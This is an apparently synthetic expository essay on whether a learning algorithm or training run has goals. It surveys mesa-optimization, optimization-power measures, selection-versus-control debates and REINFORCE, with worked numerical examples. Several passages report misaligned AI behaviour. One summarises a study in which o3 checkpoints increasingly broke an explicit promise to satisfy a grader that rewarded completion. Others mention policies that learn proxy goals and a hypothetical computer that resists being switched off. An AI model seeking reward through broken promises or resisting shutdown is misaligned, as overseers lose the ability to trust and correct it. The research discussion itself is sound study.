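# Whether the learning algorithm or training process is itself a goal-pursuing agent

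## What a training process is and what it would mean for it to have a goal

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their behaviour by hand. Developers build a program that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, show it examples or let it act, and use a second procedure, called training, to change the numbers until the results improve. People often say that gradient descent "wants" a lower loss, or that a training run "aims at" reward. They also say that evolution, the natural process they most often compare to training, "tries" to maximize fitness. Some of these sentences may be literally true, while others may be harmless shorthand or may lead to bad forecasts about the programs that training produces. Telling them apart requires knowing what training consists of and what having a goal would amount to.

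### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

The adjustable numbers are the program's parameters. A large language model, which predicts and produces text, can have many billions of them, and they determine how it responds to any input. To improve them, developers measure how badly the model is doing with a loss, a function that turns the model's outputs into a single number, where lower is better. For text, the usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of about 0.69.

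Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the slope of the loss for each parameter, or how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The update rule is the formula that moves each parameter a short distance against its slope.

A model with one parameter θ and the loss L = (θ − 3)² can illustrate gradient descent. At θ = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient, 2(θ − 3), is −6. Because the gradient is negative, raising θ slightly will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. At 0.6 the gradient is −4.8, so the next step takes θ to 1.08. Every step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten steps θ is about 2.68. Each step only computes the gradient at the current value, multiplies it by 0.1 and subtracts the result from θ, without planning a route to 3. Real training does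 this to all the parameters at once, using a gradient estimated from a small batch of data.

"Learning algorithm" here means the general procedure, such as gradient descent, before anyone has chosen a particular loss and data set. "Training process" means everything that goes into producing a given model: the data, loss, update rule and stopping rule. The distinction matters because a language model usually goes through several procedures in a row, with a succession of losses and rewards rather than a single loss. The RLHF Book, an online book on training language models with human feedback, divides the later part of training into three stages: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions and formats; preference fine-tuning, which fits it to human preferences; and reinforcement learning, which improves it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

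### Reward and policy

Reinforcement learning suits tasks for which nobody has a correct answer to copy. The model acts, and a reward function scores the result. A model that maps observations to actions is called a policy. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a paper on training robots, uses a simple reward of 1 if the robot completes its task and 0 if it does not. When the task is to open a drawer, any sequence of movements that opens it earns a reward of 1, whatever instruction the robot received. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text, and the reward function can be just as simple. The one in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) extracts the model's boxed final answer and compares it with the correct one.

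The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a training loop in which the policy acts through a batch of episodes, the reward function scores them, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make the better-scoring actions more likely. In most systems the policy never observes the reward, although an engineer could supply it as an input. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI systems that act on goals of their own, describes the same loop as a search through possible policies for one that maximizes expected reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second states what the steps tend to produce, and much of the dispute over whether training has a goal is about how much weight to give that tendency.

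### Natural selection

Evolution by natural selection also has a step that produces variants and a step that sorts them. Al-Shawaf, Zreik and Buss (2018), in *Thirteen Misunderstandings About Natural Selection*, describe the first step as random mutation, which occurs regardless of what an organism needs. In the second, variants that help their bearers reproduce become more common. A mutation for thicker fur, for example, is no more likely to occur because a mammal would benefit from it. It has to arise by chance before it can spread.

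Al-Shawaf and his co-authors also call "natural selection" a misnomer, because no agent does any selecting. Some organisms simply leave more offspring than others because of inherited differences. Harnad (1997), in *Re: "The Blind Watchmaker"*, similarly told a student that nobody needs to pick out the successful reproducers, because being selected just means reproducing successfully. In training, a person wrote the scoring rule and a computer applies it. Training, unlike evolution, therefore raises the question of whether the purpose in the process is simply that person's.

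### Selection and pursuit

When someone shakes gravel on a sieve, the large stones stay on top because they do not fit through the holes, though nothing in the sieve represents large stones. In a passage that Spiral Nature quotes, Richard Dawkins observes that waves also sort the pebbles on a beach by size, with no mind involved, because large and small pebbles respond differently to the same waves.

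A person looking for large stones in the same heap may produce the same pile as the sieve for an hour. But if the mesh tears, large stones fall through and nothing in the sieve detects the failure. If the heap runs out or someone covers it with sand, the person digs or walks to the river to find more.

The sieve is an example of selection, in which some variants are kept or strengthened because of how they scored, and nothing represents a goal. The person is an example of pursuit, which means directing one's behaviour at an outcome and adjusting the means when circumstances change. An observer can't tell from the two piles which process made them, and has to ask what would have happened under other conditions. *The Tail and the Judge* (2026), a thesis on reinforcement learning, says selection can fail because the pool of candidates contains nothing worth choosing or because the judge that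 scores them is wrong. A training process that pursued a goal would respond to these failures by searching for a better pool or correcting the judge, but in ordinary training the engineers do this.

The sieve analogy is misleading in one respect, because selection does not have to remove anything. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, imagines birds on an island so rich that every one of them survives and breeds, but one couple's descendants breed faster than the rest. In his computer version, blue balls triple in each generation and red balls double, so by the sixth count there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, and none has disappeared. Reinforcement learning is more like this than like a sieve, because it shifts probability from some actions to others and seldom deletes a behaviour outright.

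Luque also recounts the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* and selection *of*, which Sober illustrated with a toy. Balls of several sizes fall through layers of progressively smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which are also green, reach the bottom. There is selection *for* smallness, because size determines which balls get through, and selection *of* green balls, because the smallest balls are green. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a related difficulty in machine learning. If every door in the training mazes is red, a reward for reaching doors strengthens a policy of heading for red things as much as a policy of heading for doors. The scores cannot distinguish the two policies until a maze includes a blue door.

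Gradient descent doesn't closely resemble either the sieve or the person. Unlike the sieve, it recomputes the slope at every step and adjusts its direction. But if the developers chose a bad loss, it will reduce that loss as steadily as it would a good one.

### Three grades of goal

Saying that a thing has a goal can be a strong claim or a very weak one. The strong claim is that it has a literal goal, meaning that something in it represents an outcome and steers its behaviour towards that outcome, as the thought of large stones steers the person at the heap.

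A more cautious speaker ascribes an as-if goal to a thing, which helps predict what it will do without making any claim about what is inside it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" in this way. A model has a reward-seeking motivation if its choices are well described as favouring whatever it believes will bring reward. The essay explicitly makes no claim that any part of the network is structured like a motivation or a belief.

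The weakest claim is only that a process leads to a certain result, as when water collects at the bottom of a valley. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without aiming at anything.

It is easy to present a mere result as an as-if goal, because one can invent an objective for any object. Hubinger and colleagues do this by assigning a score of 1 to whatever the object does and 0 to everything else. A bottle cap maximizes such an objective perfectly, but describing it this way teaches us nothing about it. An as-if goal is worth ascribing only if doing so helps us predict behaviour we have not already seen.

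### Four possible bearers of the goal

Suppose a laboratory is training a robot to open drawers, and someone says "the system wants reward". Whether that is true depends on what "the system" refers to.

It could refer to the learning algorithm in general, such as a textbook reinforcement-learning method. In that case the sentence is false, or perhaps empty, because the algorithm has no reward function yet. The same code will train the robot to keep drawers shut if someone swaps the rewards of 1 and 0.

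If "the training process" refers to one training run, with its own reward function, tasks and starting parameters, then there is a definite quantity, reward, that a successful run increases. Saying that the process aims at reward is then roughly right as a report of that result. The main dispute is whether it is also right to describe the process as if it had this goal, or even to say that it literally has it.

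The sentence makes a factual claim when it is about the trained model, and the answer varies from model to model. A robot that has learned to pull any handle it sees may earn the reward every time and contain nothing that represents reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish such a model from one that follows its grader, the automated process that scores it. The researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and in the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

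The models were checkpoints (saved intermediate states) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 within a single run, and "it wants reward" went from a poor description to a fairly good one, at least on this task. Højmark and colleagues treat the tendency as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. Their measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

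Finally, "the system" might loosely include the people who set up the run. They are the only candidates that everyone agrees have goals, but the sentence is usually false of them. They want open drawers, so if a faulty sensor gave the robot a 1 for a closed drawer, they would repair the sensor.

### Why the answer matters

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a process that selects for reward does not always produce a model whose goal is reward, so a model's goals cannot be inferred from its reward function alone. Turner's example is evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced humans, who mostly do not have it as their goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that quite different motivations can score equally well in training. A model might seek reward itself, seek reward as a means to some later aim, or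 have a mix of narrower drives and habits that together happen to earn the maximum reward. The sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that these differences matter in practice because models that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes once deployed.

Facts about the process still support some predictions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models on tasks in which they act, observe the result and act again. Models rewarded only for the final outcome behaved most like a planner that takes all the remaining steps into account. Models rewarded for immediate progress behaved more like a rule that looks one step ahead. A third group received step-by-step rewards designed to leave the best overall policies unchanged, and these models also behaved like the planner. The results depended on which behaviour the reward ranked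 highest, not on the timing of the reward in itself.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and models how a policy's preferences shift when developers train it on one goal after another. In its equations, each stage changes the policy's weights until the current goal reaches a fixed value, and other objects gain value according to how similar the network's architecture makes them to that goal. The paper reports a good fit to its data. The predictions come from the reward, the order of training and the architecture, so neither study needs to assume that training has a goal of its own or passes one on to the model.

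Whether a training run has goals also affects who is responsible for what it produces. If it is like a sieve, with no goals of its own, the people who set it up are responsible for the result and can't excuse themselves by saying the algorithm wanted it. Hubinger and colleagues likewise attribute the optimization behind a bottle cap to its human designer. If a run pursued its own goals, as an employee can, there would be a case for dividing the blame. But people can also be responsible for outcomes nobody intended, as a builder is for a wall that falls down. Højmark and colleagues conclude that training for capabilities can make a model seek reward as a side effect, even if nobody intended it.

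### Five views

The literature contains five main answers to the question of where the goal lies.

- Training is itself an optimizer, and the loss or reward is its objective. Hubinger and colleagues speak of it in this way, while adding that they generally do not picture it as an intelligent agent.
- Training has no goal at all; loss and reward only strengthen some computations and weaken others. Turner and *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* are the usual references.
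- Training has as-if goals, and it is legitimate to say that it "seeks" a low loss wherever saying so yields good predictions.
- The agent is the whole learner, the policy together with the rule that updates it. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, comes close to this in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he treats acting and learning as things that always go together.
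- The goals belong to the developers, and to the loop of designing, training, testing and retraining that they run.

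## The view that training is an optimizer with an objective

The simplest argument that training literally has an objective is that developers write one into the training program. Part of that program computes the loss, and every change to the parameters depends on it. An observer therefore does not have to guess the objective from behaviour.

### Search guided by an objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A navigation program that compares routes by travel time fits this definition. They argue that a learning algorithm does too, because it searches through possible parameter settings and improves them with respect to some objective. When training produces a model that runs a search of its own,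 they call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the model a mesa-optimizer.

Whether a system counts as an optimizer here depends on how it works internally, not on what it achieves. An image classifier makes few errors because training adjusted it to make few, but it doesn't usually search for anything when it labels a photograph. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its maker or its training optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose, but only some have goals. In these terms, a training run has a goal, and the classifier it produces may have none.

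Even in this strongest form of the view, Hubinger and colleagues generally think of the base optimizer as a straightforward optimization algorithm, "not as an intelligent agent choosing to create a subagent". They add in a footnote that some of their considerations would still apply if it were such an agent. They also hoped to replace the older term "optimization daemons", partly because it made people think of something human.

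In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger explained why the definition depends on a system's internal workings. He wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and behaviour alone can't settle that because two models may act identically throughout training even if one runs a search and the other follows rules of thumb. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent mostly responds to behaviour and that researchers can say very little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed, but replied that the two models might act very differently in new situations. Inspecting the training process itself is hardly a problem, since anyone with the code can read the update rule.

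Whether a program is an optimizer by the 2019 definition depends on how its code is written. In the earlier example with the loss (θ − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, the update simplifies to "replace θ with 0.8θ + 0.6". A program with only that line produces the same sequence of 0, 0.6, 1.08 and so on, but it contains no loss and makes no comparisons. Only the full program is therefore an optimizer by that definition.

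Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training has such an objective, because the software derives the gradient from a loss that a person wrote, but natural selection does not, because nothing in nature computes an organism's fitness. They nevertheless use evolution as an example of a base optimizer, while warning that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. They also use the word "search" loosely, since gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters at a time without comparing several candidates and choosing among them.

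### How small a target training hits

An older approach ignores the inside of a system. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits. This requires a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and a measure of how much of the space any group of outcomes takes up. If a fraction *p* of the space ranks at least as high as the outcome the process reached, the process's optimization power is log₂(1/*p*) bits. For example, an outcome that only one random draw in a million would match or beat scores about 19.9 bits.

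Suppose θ in the example could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. At the start θ is 0, and values from 0 to 6 do at least as well, so *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.7 bits. After ten steps θ is about 2.68. Only values between 2.68 and 3.32 do at least as well, so *p* is about 0.064 and the score is about 4 bits. Each step adds roughly a third of a bit.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly drawn starting parameters would already behave almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model. It came to one in a number with 360 million zeros, or about 1.2 billion bits. Yudkowsky's measure would give fewer bits, because it counts every network at least as good as the trained one, while this estimate counts only networks that behave like it.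 The estimate doesn't show how many fewer. Scherlis and Belrose also report that the region of parameters that behave like the model shrinks as a language model trains, which fits the view that training closes in on an ever smaller target.

The score depends heavily on the choice of measure. If θ could range from 0 to 20, the result after ten steps would score one bit higher, although the program had done nothing different. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this objection by asking what "a million random tries" means. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) addresses it by assuming a default distribution, which describes what would be expected to happen without any action, or after some standard action. A training run has an obvious default in the random distribution that supplies its starting parameters, so the objection is weaker here than in cases with no obvious default.

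A more serious limitation is that the measure doesn't depend on how a process reached its target. Scherlis and Belrose discuss the Guess & Check procedure, which draws parameters at random until it finds a network whose training loss is under some threshold. This would be hopeless in practice for a large network, but if it did succeed, it would score exactly as many bits as gradient descent at the same loss. One reader objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that the measure doesn't count the number of trials. Yudkowsky, answering a similar comment, called that a question about effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. This is a fair defence, but it means that a high score is evidence of a good result and not of anything that steered towards it.

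Yudkowsky says that describing something as an optimizer is useful only when people can't foresee the intermediate steps in detail but can foresee a narrow final result. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants heads predicts nothing more than saying that it always lands heads.

An engineer often can't foresee which parameters a training run will end with, but can still expect the loss to be low. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to otherwise identical runs. During an early "chaotic" phase, these changes reliably sent the runs towards distinct low points of the loss. The effect faded quickly as training went on.

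### A tendency that survives disturbance

In the AXRP interview, Hubinger mentioned a rival definition by the researcher Alex Flint. Flint considers whole physical systems and does not ask which part does the optimizing. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point within a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A building site with its workers is an example, because the workers will still finish the house if someone knocks down a wall overnight.

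For a training run, the system is the computer, its program and its data. The basin contains the starting parameters from which the run succeeds. The target has to be the whole set of low-loss networks rather than one particular network, given what Kwok and colleagues found.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) divides the basin more finely, grouping starting parameters by the function a network learns when trained from them. The training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual small-batch version of gradient descent. The size of each smaller basin is the probability that training finds the corresponding function.

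If someone overwrites θ with 50 halfway through the one-parameter run, the next step moves it to 40.6, and twenty steps after the interference it is back at about 3.5. Few computer programs recover like this when someone changes a variable mid-run.

Raising the step size from 0.1 to 1.1, by contrast, makes training diverge. The first step from 0 overshoots to 6.6, the loss rises from 9 to about 13, and every later step increases it further. Flint's framework allows for this, because he expects many systems to tolerate changes to the thing being optimized but not to the machinery that optimizes it. He also suggests that if a tiny change can give a system a new target, this may indicate something resembling an agent. Training is very easy to redirect this way. Replacing the 3 in the loss with −5 makes the same program converge to −5, although a person makes the replacement.

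One objection to Flint's definition is that its clause about disturbances adds nothing. The first half already implies that the system will head for the target after any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin, and the definition doesn't cover disturbances that push it outside. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of systems that change over time.

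The objection seems right, at least for disturbances that change only the system's current state. Overwriting θ with 50 amounts to starting a new run at 50, and the run recovers because the slope leads downhill from 50 as well as from 0. A ball in a bowl recovers for a similar reason. Such recovery can make training look persistent. Flint treats a growing tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent, so training could also meet his definition without being a goal-directed agent.

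The three definitions can be compared on four ways of minimizing (θ − 3)².

| Method | Searches using a represented objective | Hits a small target | Returns to the target from many starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a written loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating "replace θ with 0.8θ + 0.6" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guess & Check with a strict threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Solving 2(θ − 3) = 0 by algebra | No | Yes | No, as there is no path to disturb |

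Gradient descent passes all three tests, which is good evidence that "training optimizes" is literally true. But Guess & Check, which only draws numbers and discards most of them, also passes, so even a very simple process can meet these definitions.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, responded to Hubinger and colleagues by arguing that "optimizer" covers two clusters of things, selection and control. His typical case of selection is simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a candidate, such as a set of network weights, and receives a score for each version. It can try any candidate at any time, earlier trials don't change how good later candidates are, and only the final output matters.

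His typical example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and steering, and it flies only one path, with no chance to go back and try another. The target is small only compared with all the paths the missile might have flown. Judging the missile's optimization power therefore requires deciding what would have happened otherwise, whereas a selection process's output can be compared with a random candidate.

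Demski's "selection" covers much more than what a sieve does. It includes any search over candidates, such as a chess program's search through thousands of moves, rating each by its chances of winning. Unlike the sieve, the chess program represents a goal. Someone can therefore agree with Demski that training is selection without taking a position on whether training has a goal.

Demski classes SGD firmly as selection, even though its feedback is imperfect. Of the several ways he tries to make the distinction, he thinks the best is to ask whether only the end result matters or every step does. It doesn't matter if gradient descent produces useless networks for a million steps, as long as the last one is good. But a website owner would be reluctant to run gradient descent on live code, because performance can drop sharply before it improves. Demski admits that natural selection doesn't fit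 this test, since he counts it as selection although it seems to work on live organisms throughout.

Demski observes that the founders of reinforcement learning had a continuously acting learner in mind, but that people now mostly use it to produce effective agents rather than as an effective agent itself. A laboratory training a robot to open drawers doesn't care about thousands of failed attempts. If the robot kept learning in someone's kitchen, each failure would matter, and the process would look more like control.

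Selection can also involve some control. A good search has to choose what to try next, because each trial uses computing time that can't be recovered. Gradient descent does a little of this when it uses the slope to choose its next point. Demski also mentions estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which build a model of which candidates are likely to score well. A search could in principle use such a model to plan its next trial, running a second search inside the first. A training algorithm that did this would be closer to an agent than plain gradient descent, which doesn't build a model of the loss or plan beyond the next step.

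The distinction also reveals a gap in the 2019 definition. A plant achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent search, and a guided missile may steer by fixed formulas, so neither would count as an optimizer. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like before they start to search. If he is right, the definition leaves out some of the more agent-like systems while including Guess & Check, so meeting it is only weak evidence of agency. However, he also considers the possibility that selection and control are two ways of analysing the same thing, and he ends by calling himself "somewhat confused" about the issue.

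### Gradient descent without a loss

Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimizers, but readers have disagreed over whether an algorithm without a specified loss function can be one. The dispute arose over GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that will work towards almost anything a user asks for. One side argued that if GPT-4 wasn't an optimizer because it had no fixed target, then gradient descent wouldn't be one either, because it lowers whatever function a programmer gives it. In that case the models it produces could hardly be *mesa*-optimizers, since there would be no base optimizer above them.

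The other side replied that "gradient descent" has two meanings. It can mean a general procedure, GD(*f*, *o*), that takes a model *f* and an objective *o* as inputs. It can also mean the procedure with the objective already fixed, GD*ₒ*(*f*), which takes only a model and improves it by that objective. Hubinger and colleagues' phrase "the base objective" makes sense only for the second meaning.

The one-parameter example supports this reply, because without a loss the program has no slope to compute and can't take a step. The training run therefore has the represented objective that the definition requires, but the textbook algorithm doesn't. The first side is still right that flexibility doesn't disqualify a system from being an optimizer, since a system can optimize one thing today and another tomorrow.

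This specifies what the view is about but also narrows the claim. A language model's loss or reward changes from one stage of training to the next, so "the objective of training" may not refer to a single function used throughout.

### From optimizer to agent

Joar Skalse, who wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, distinguishes in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) between a system that solves a computational optimization problem and one that optimizes its environment, as a person does by reliably pushing events in some direction. The rest of the argument depends on this distinction. His examples of the first kind include gradient descent and a linear program solver, which finds the best value of a simple formula under given constraints.

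A system can be one kind of optimizer without being the other. If an engineer connected the solver to a robot, we would have no reason to expect its answers to move the robot anywhere in particular. A simple reinforcement-learning agent that stores its estimates in a table can come to push its surroundings in a definite direction without running an internal optimization algorithm. Skalse finds that some arguments about AI risk start with a program that is very good at solving problems and end with one that acquires resources and resists interruption, without explaining how an optimizer in the first sense becomes one in the second.

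The main reply is that solving a problem can't be cleanly separated from changing the world, because every algorithm runs on a physical machine and changes at least the contents of some memory cells. On this reasoning, a training run also optimizes its environment, because it pushes the stored parameters towards low loss. Skalse answers by comparing two computers. One solves linear programs very quickly, and the other solves them and also tries to stop people from switching it off. The two clearly differ, but the first may be the better solver, so the difference can't be one of optimizing power.

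The answer is persuasive but limited. It doesn't prove that a problem-solver could never become the second kind of computer, and Skalse accepts that one should check for leaks case by case. But none of the three definitions of optimization distinguishes between his two computers, so proving that training meets all three doesn't show that it resembles the second.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar concession in a footnote, where they assume that search gives a system enough structure for one to expect coherent objectives, meaning a consistent push in some direction, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. In the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, one commenter treats the definitions of "agent" and "optimizer" as open research questions. The commenter suggests a rough scale on which a system is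 more of an optimizer the more reliably it reaches its target, regardless of where it starts and what obstacles people put in its way.

Training can reach a low loss from many starting points, but it copes badly with obstacles. A run with a fixed loss literally optimizes, but agency would require some sign that the process pursues its goal by changing its methods when they stop working. If the step size is too large, say 1.1, the loss can rise after every step while the program carries on exactly as before. An engineer could add a line that halves the step size whenever the loss rises, and the program would then recover from this failure, but it would still do nothing about mislabelled data or a faulty sensor.

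## The view that training only selects and reinforces

People who deny that training has a goal usually accept that it lowers the loss. They say it does so the way natural selection fits animals to their surroundings, by keeping or strengthening what worked, without anything in the process aiming at the result. The argument comes from biology, and its best-known version is in Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*.

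### The blind watchmaker and the weasel program

In *Good Design*, Dawkins describes bats that find their way by echo. They have to shriek loudly to get an echo and need very sensitive ears to hear it, but the shriek could damage those ears. Radar engineers in the Second World War solved the same problem by disconnecting the receiving aerial during each outgoing pulse. Some bats have muscles that mute the ear just before each cry and relax in time for the echo, and *Tadarida* can do this 50 times a second.

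According to Dawkins, a human watchmaker arranges cogs and springs with a future use in mind, but natural selection produced such a mechanism without foresight or purpose. The essay *evolution sees* quotes his watchmaker passage in order to dispute it.

Dawkins attributes the appearance of design to cumulative selection, in which each generation starts from what the last one preserved. He wrote a small program to show how much difference this makes. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸ or about 10⁴⁰ possible strings, so typing whole lines at random would be hopeless. The program instead starts with a random string, makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy that most resembles the target, and repeats the process from that copy. In Dawkins's printed example, it reached the target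 in 43 generations.

He also warned that the program is misleading because natural selection has no distant target. An organism's survival and reproduction depend on how well it does now, not on how closely it resembles a future ideal.

A training run with a written loss is closer to the weasel program than to natural selection, because someone chose its scoring rule in advance. The likeness is almost exact for the loss (θ − 3)², which contains the 3 just as Dawkins's code contains the phrase. It is weaker for a language model, because the training text contains the correct next words but nothing in the program contains the parameters that would predict them. A reward for opening a drawer specifies even less, since it leaves the robot's movements entirely open.

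So Dawkins's argument might imply that training has no foresight, but it doesn't imply that training has no target. The weasel program has a target but doesn't look ahead. It keeps whichever phrase is currently closest to the target, and never accepts a worse one, even if it could lead to a better one later. Plain gradient descent doesn't look ahead either, but it does compute which way to move. The weasel program and training methods called evolution strategies instead make random changes and score them.

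A defender of the selection view can add that the target belongs to the person who typed it. Dawkins said something similar about another of his programs, in which a person picks one of several computer-drawn figures to breed from. He called the human eye the selecting agent and the process artificial selection. Preference fine-tuning closely resembles this process.

### What selection explains

A process can select *for* a trait without wanting it, if Sober (2008) is right that "selection for" is a causal notion. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* replies to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that claims about selection for a trait need either an agent who consciously chooses or general laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature provides neither. On Sober's account, there is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, whereas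 selection *of* a trait requires only that its bearers do better on average. Biologists can therefore find that farm pests experienced selection for resistance to DDT without supposing that anyone chose it.

Sober adds that Fodor's supposed laws leave out the environment. A trait is fitter only under certain conditions. Similarly, what training selects for depends on the training environment as well as the reward function. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with only red doors, heading for red things causes a policy to reach doors, so by Sober's definition training selects for that habit too.

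Sober argued earlier that selection can explain the makeup of a group but not why its individual members have the traits they do. Suppose a school admits to one room only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why the room contains only good readers, but the explanation for why any particular child can read lies in that child's lessons and practice. If training works like the admission rule, then selection explains why a laboratory has a capable model but not how that model became capable.

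The philosopher Karen Neander replied that natural selection, unlike admission to a classroom, is cumulative. What selection preserves in one generation affects which new variants are likely to appear in the next. In the weasel program, a random string has about one chance in 10⁴⁰ of being the whole phrase. But if a string already has 27 characters right, changing one character at random completes it about once in 728 tries. Earlier rounds of selection made that difference, so they help explain how the finished phrase came about.

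*The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012) describes how Sober later restated his argument in terms of a family tree. A parent with trait G has two offspring, while a rival with trait B has none. If selection had favoured B instead, those offspring would either never have existed or still have had G. Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why either of them has G rather than B.

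Birch objects that Sober's test treats a cause as relevant only if changing it would have produced the alternative. Suppose a traveller can't get from London to Paris because of leaves on the line and a drivers' strike. Removing either obstacle alone wouldn't get the traveller to Paris, so by Sober's test neither helps explain the delay. The objection seems sound, but it only removes Sober's reason for his conclusion. To defend the opposite view, Birch turns to a different account of explanation.

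Some training resembles admission to a classroom. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a loop that runs many instances of the same model, carries those whose actions earned a reward into the next round and drops the rest. Gradient descent, however, alters the parameters of one continuing network, much as a teacher changes what a child already in the room can do. "Reinforcement" therefore describes this kind of training better than "selection" does, and even if Sober is right about organisms, the updates are among the causes of the particular model's behaviour.

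### How reward enters the update

The clearest case of reinforcement is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Let π_θ(*a*) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to action *a*, and let *r*(*a*) be the reward for that action. The policy's expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(*a*) *r*(*a*),

where the sum covers all possible actions. Its gradient is Σ *r*(*a*) ∇π_θ(*a*). Nobody can usually compute this sum, because it includes the rewards for actions the policy has never tried.

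A small piece of algebra gets around the problem. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π_θ(*a*) = ∇π_θ(*a*)/π_θ(*a*), so ∇π_θ(*a*) equals π_θ(*a*) ∇log π_θ(*a*). Substituting this gives

∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(*a*) *r*(*a*) ∇log π_θ(*a*).

This is an average weighted by the policy's own probabilities, and a program can estimate it simply by letting the policy act. After one sampled action *a*, with a step size α, the update is

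θ ← θ + α *r*(*a*) ∇log π_θ(*a*).

The last factor is the direction that makes the sampled action more likely. The reward determines how far to move in that direction or, if negative, how far to move the opposite way.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of reinforcement learning algorithms and showed that their weight changes follow the gradient of expected reward. Williams emphasised that the algorithms do this without explicitly computing gradient estimates or storing the information needed to compute them.

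REINFORCE receives individual rewards and uses them as multipliers on its updates. It tends to raise expected reward, but no line of the program has to calculate expected reward. This weakens the argument that training is an optimizer because its program contains the objective, although a person still wrote the reward function.

### A two-armed bandit

A bandit is a problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a reward for each choice. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 1 and arm B always gives a reward of 10. The policy has two adjustable scores, called logits, h_A for arm A and h_B for arm B. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, so the probability of choosing A is e^(h_A)/(e^(h_A) + e^(h_B)). Both logits start at 0, so the policy chooses each arm with probability 0.5 and its expected reward is 5.5.

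Suppose the first draw is A. The slope of log π(A) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the logits become 0.05 and −0.05, and the probability of choosing A, the worse arm, rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the first draw is B, the same formula moves the logits ten times as far in the other direction.

| First draw | Reward | Probability of A afterwards | Expected reward afterwards |
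|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.525 | 5.28 |
| B | 10 | 0.269 | 7.58 |

Each draw is equally likely, so on average A's logit changes by half of 0.05 plus half of −0.5, or −0.225, and B's changes by +0.225. The expected update makes B more likely, but in half of all runs the first step lowers expected reward.

About one in 180 runs will be unlucky enough to draw A ten times in a row, and by then the probability of A will have reached 0.69. But Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that this kind of algorithm converges to the best arm even with a constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence with probability 1 for any constant step size.

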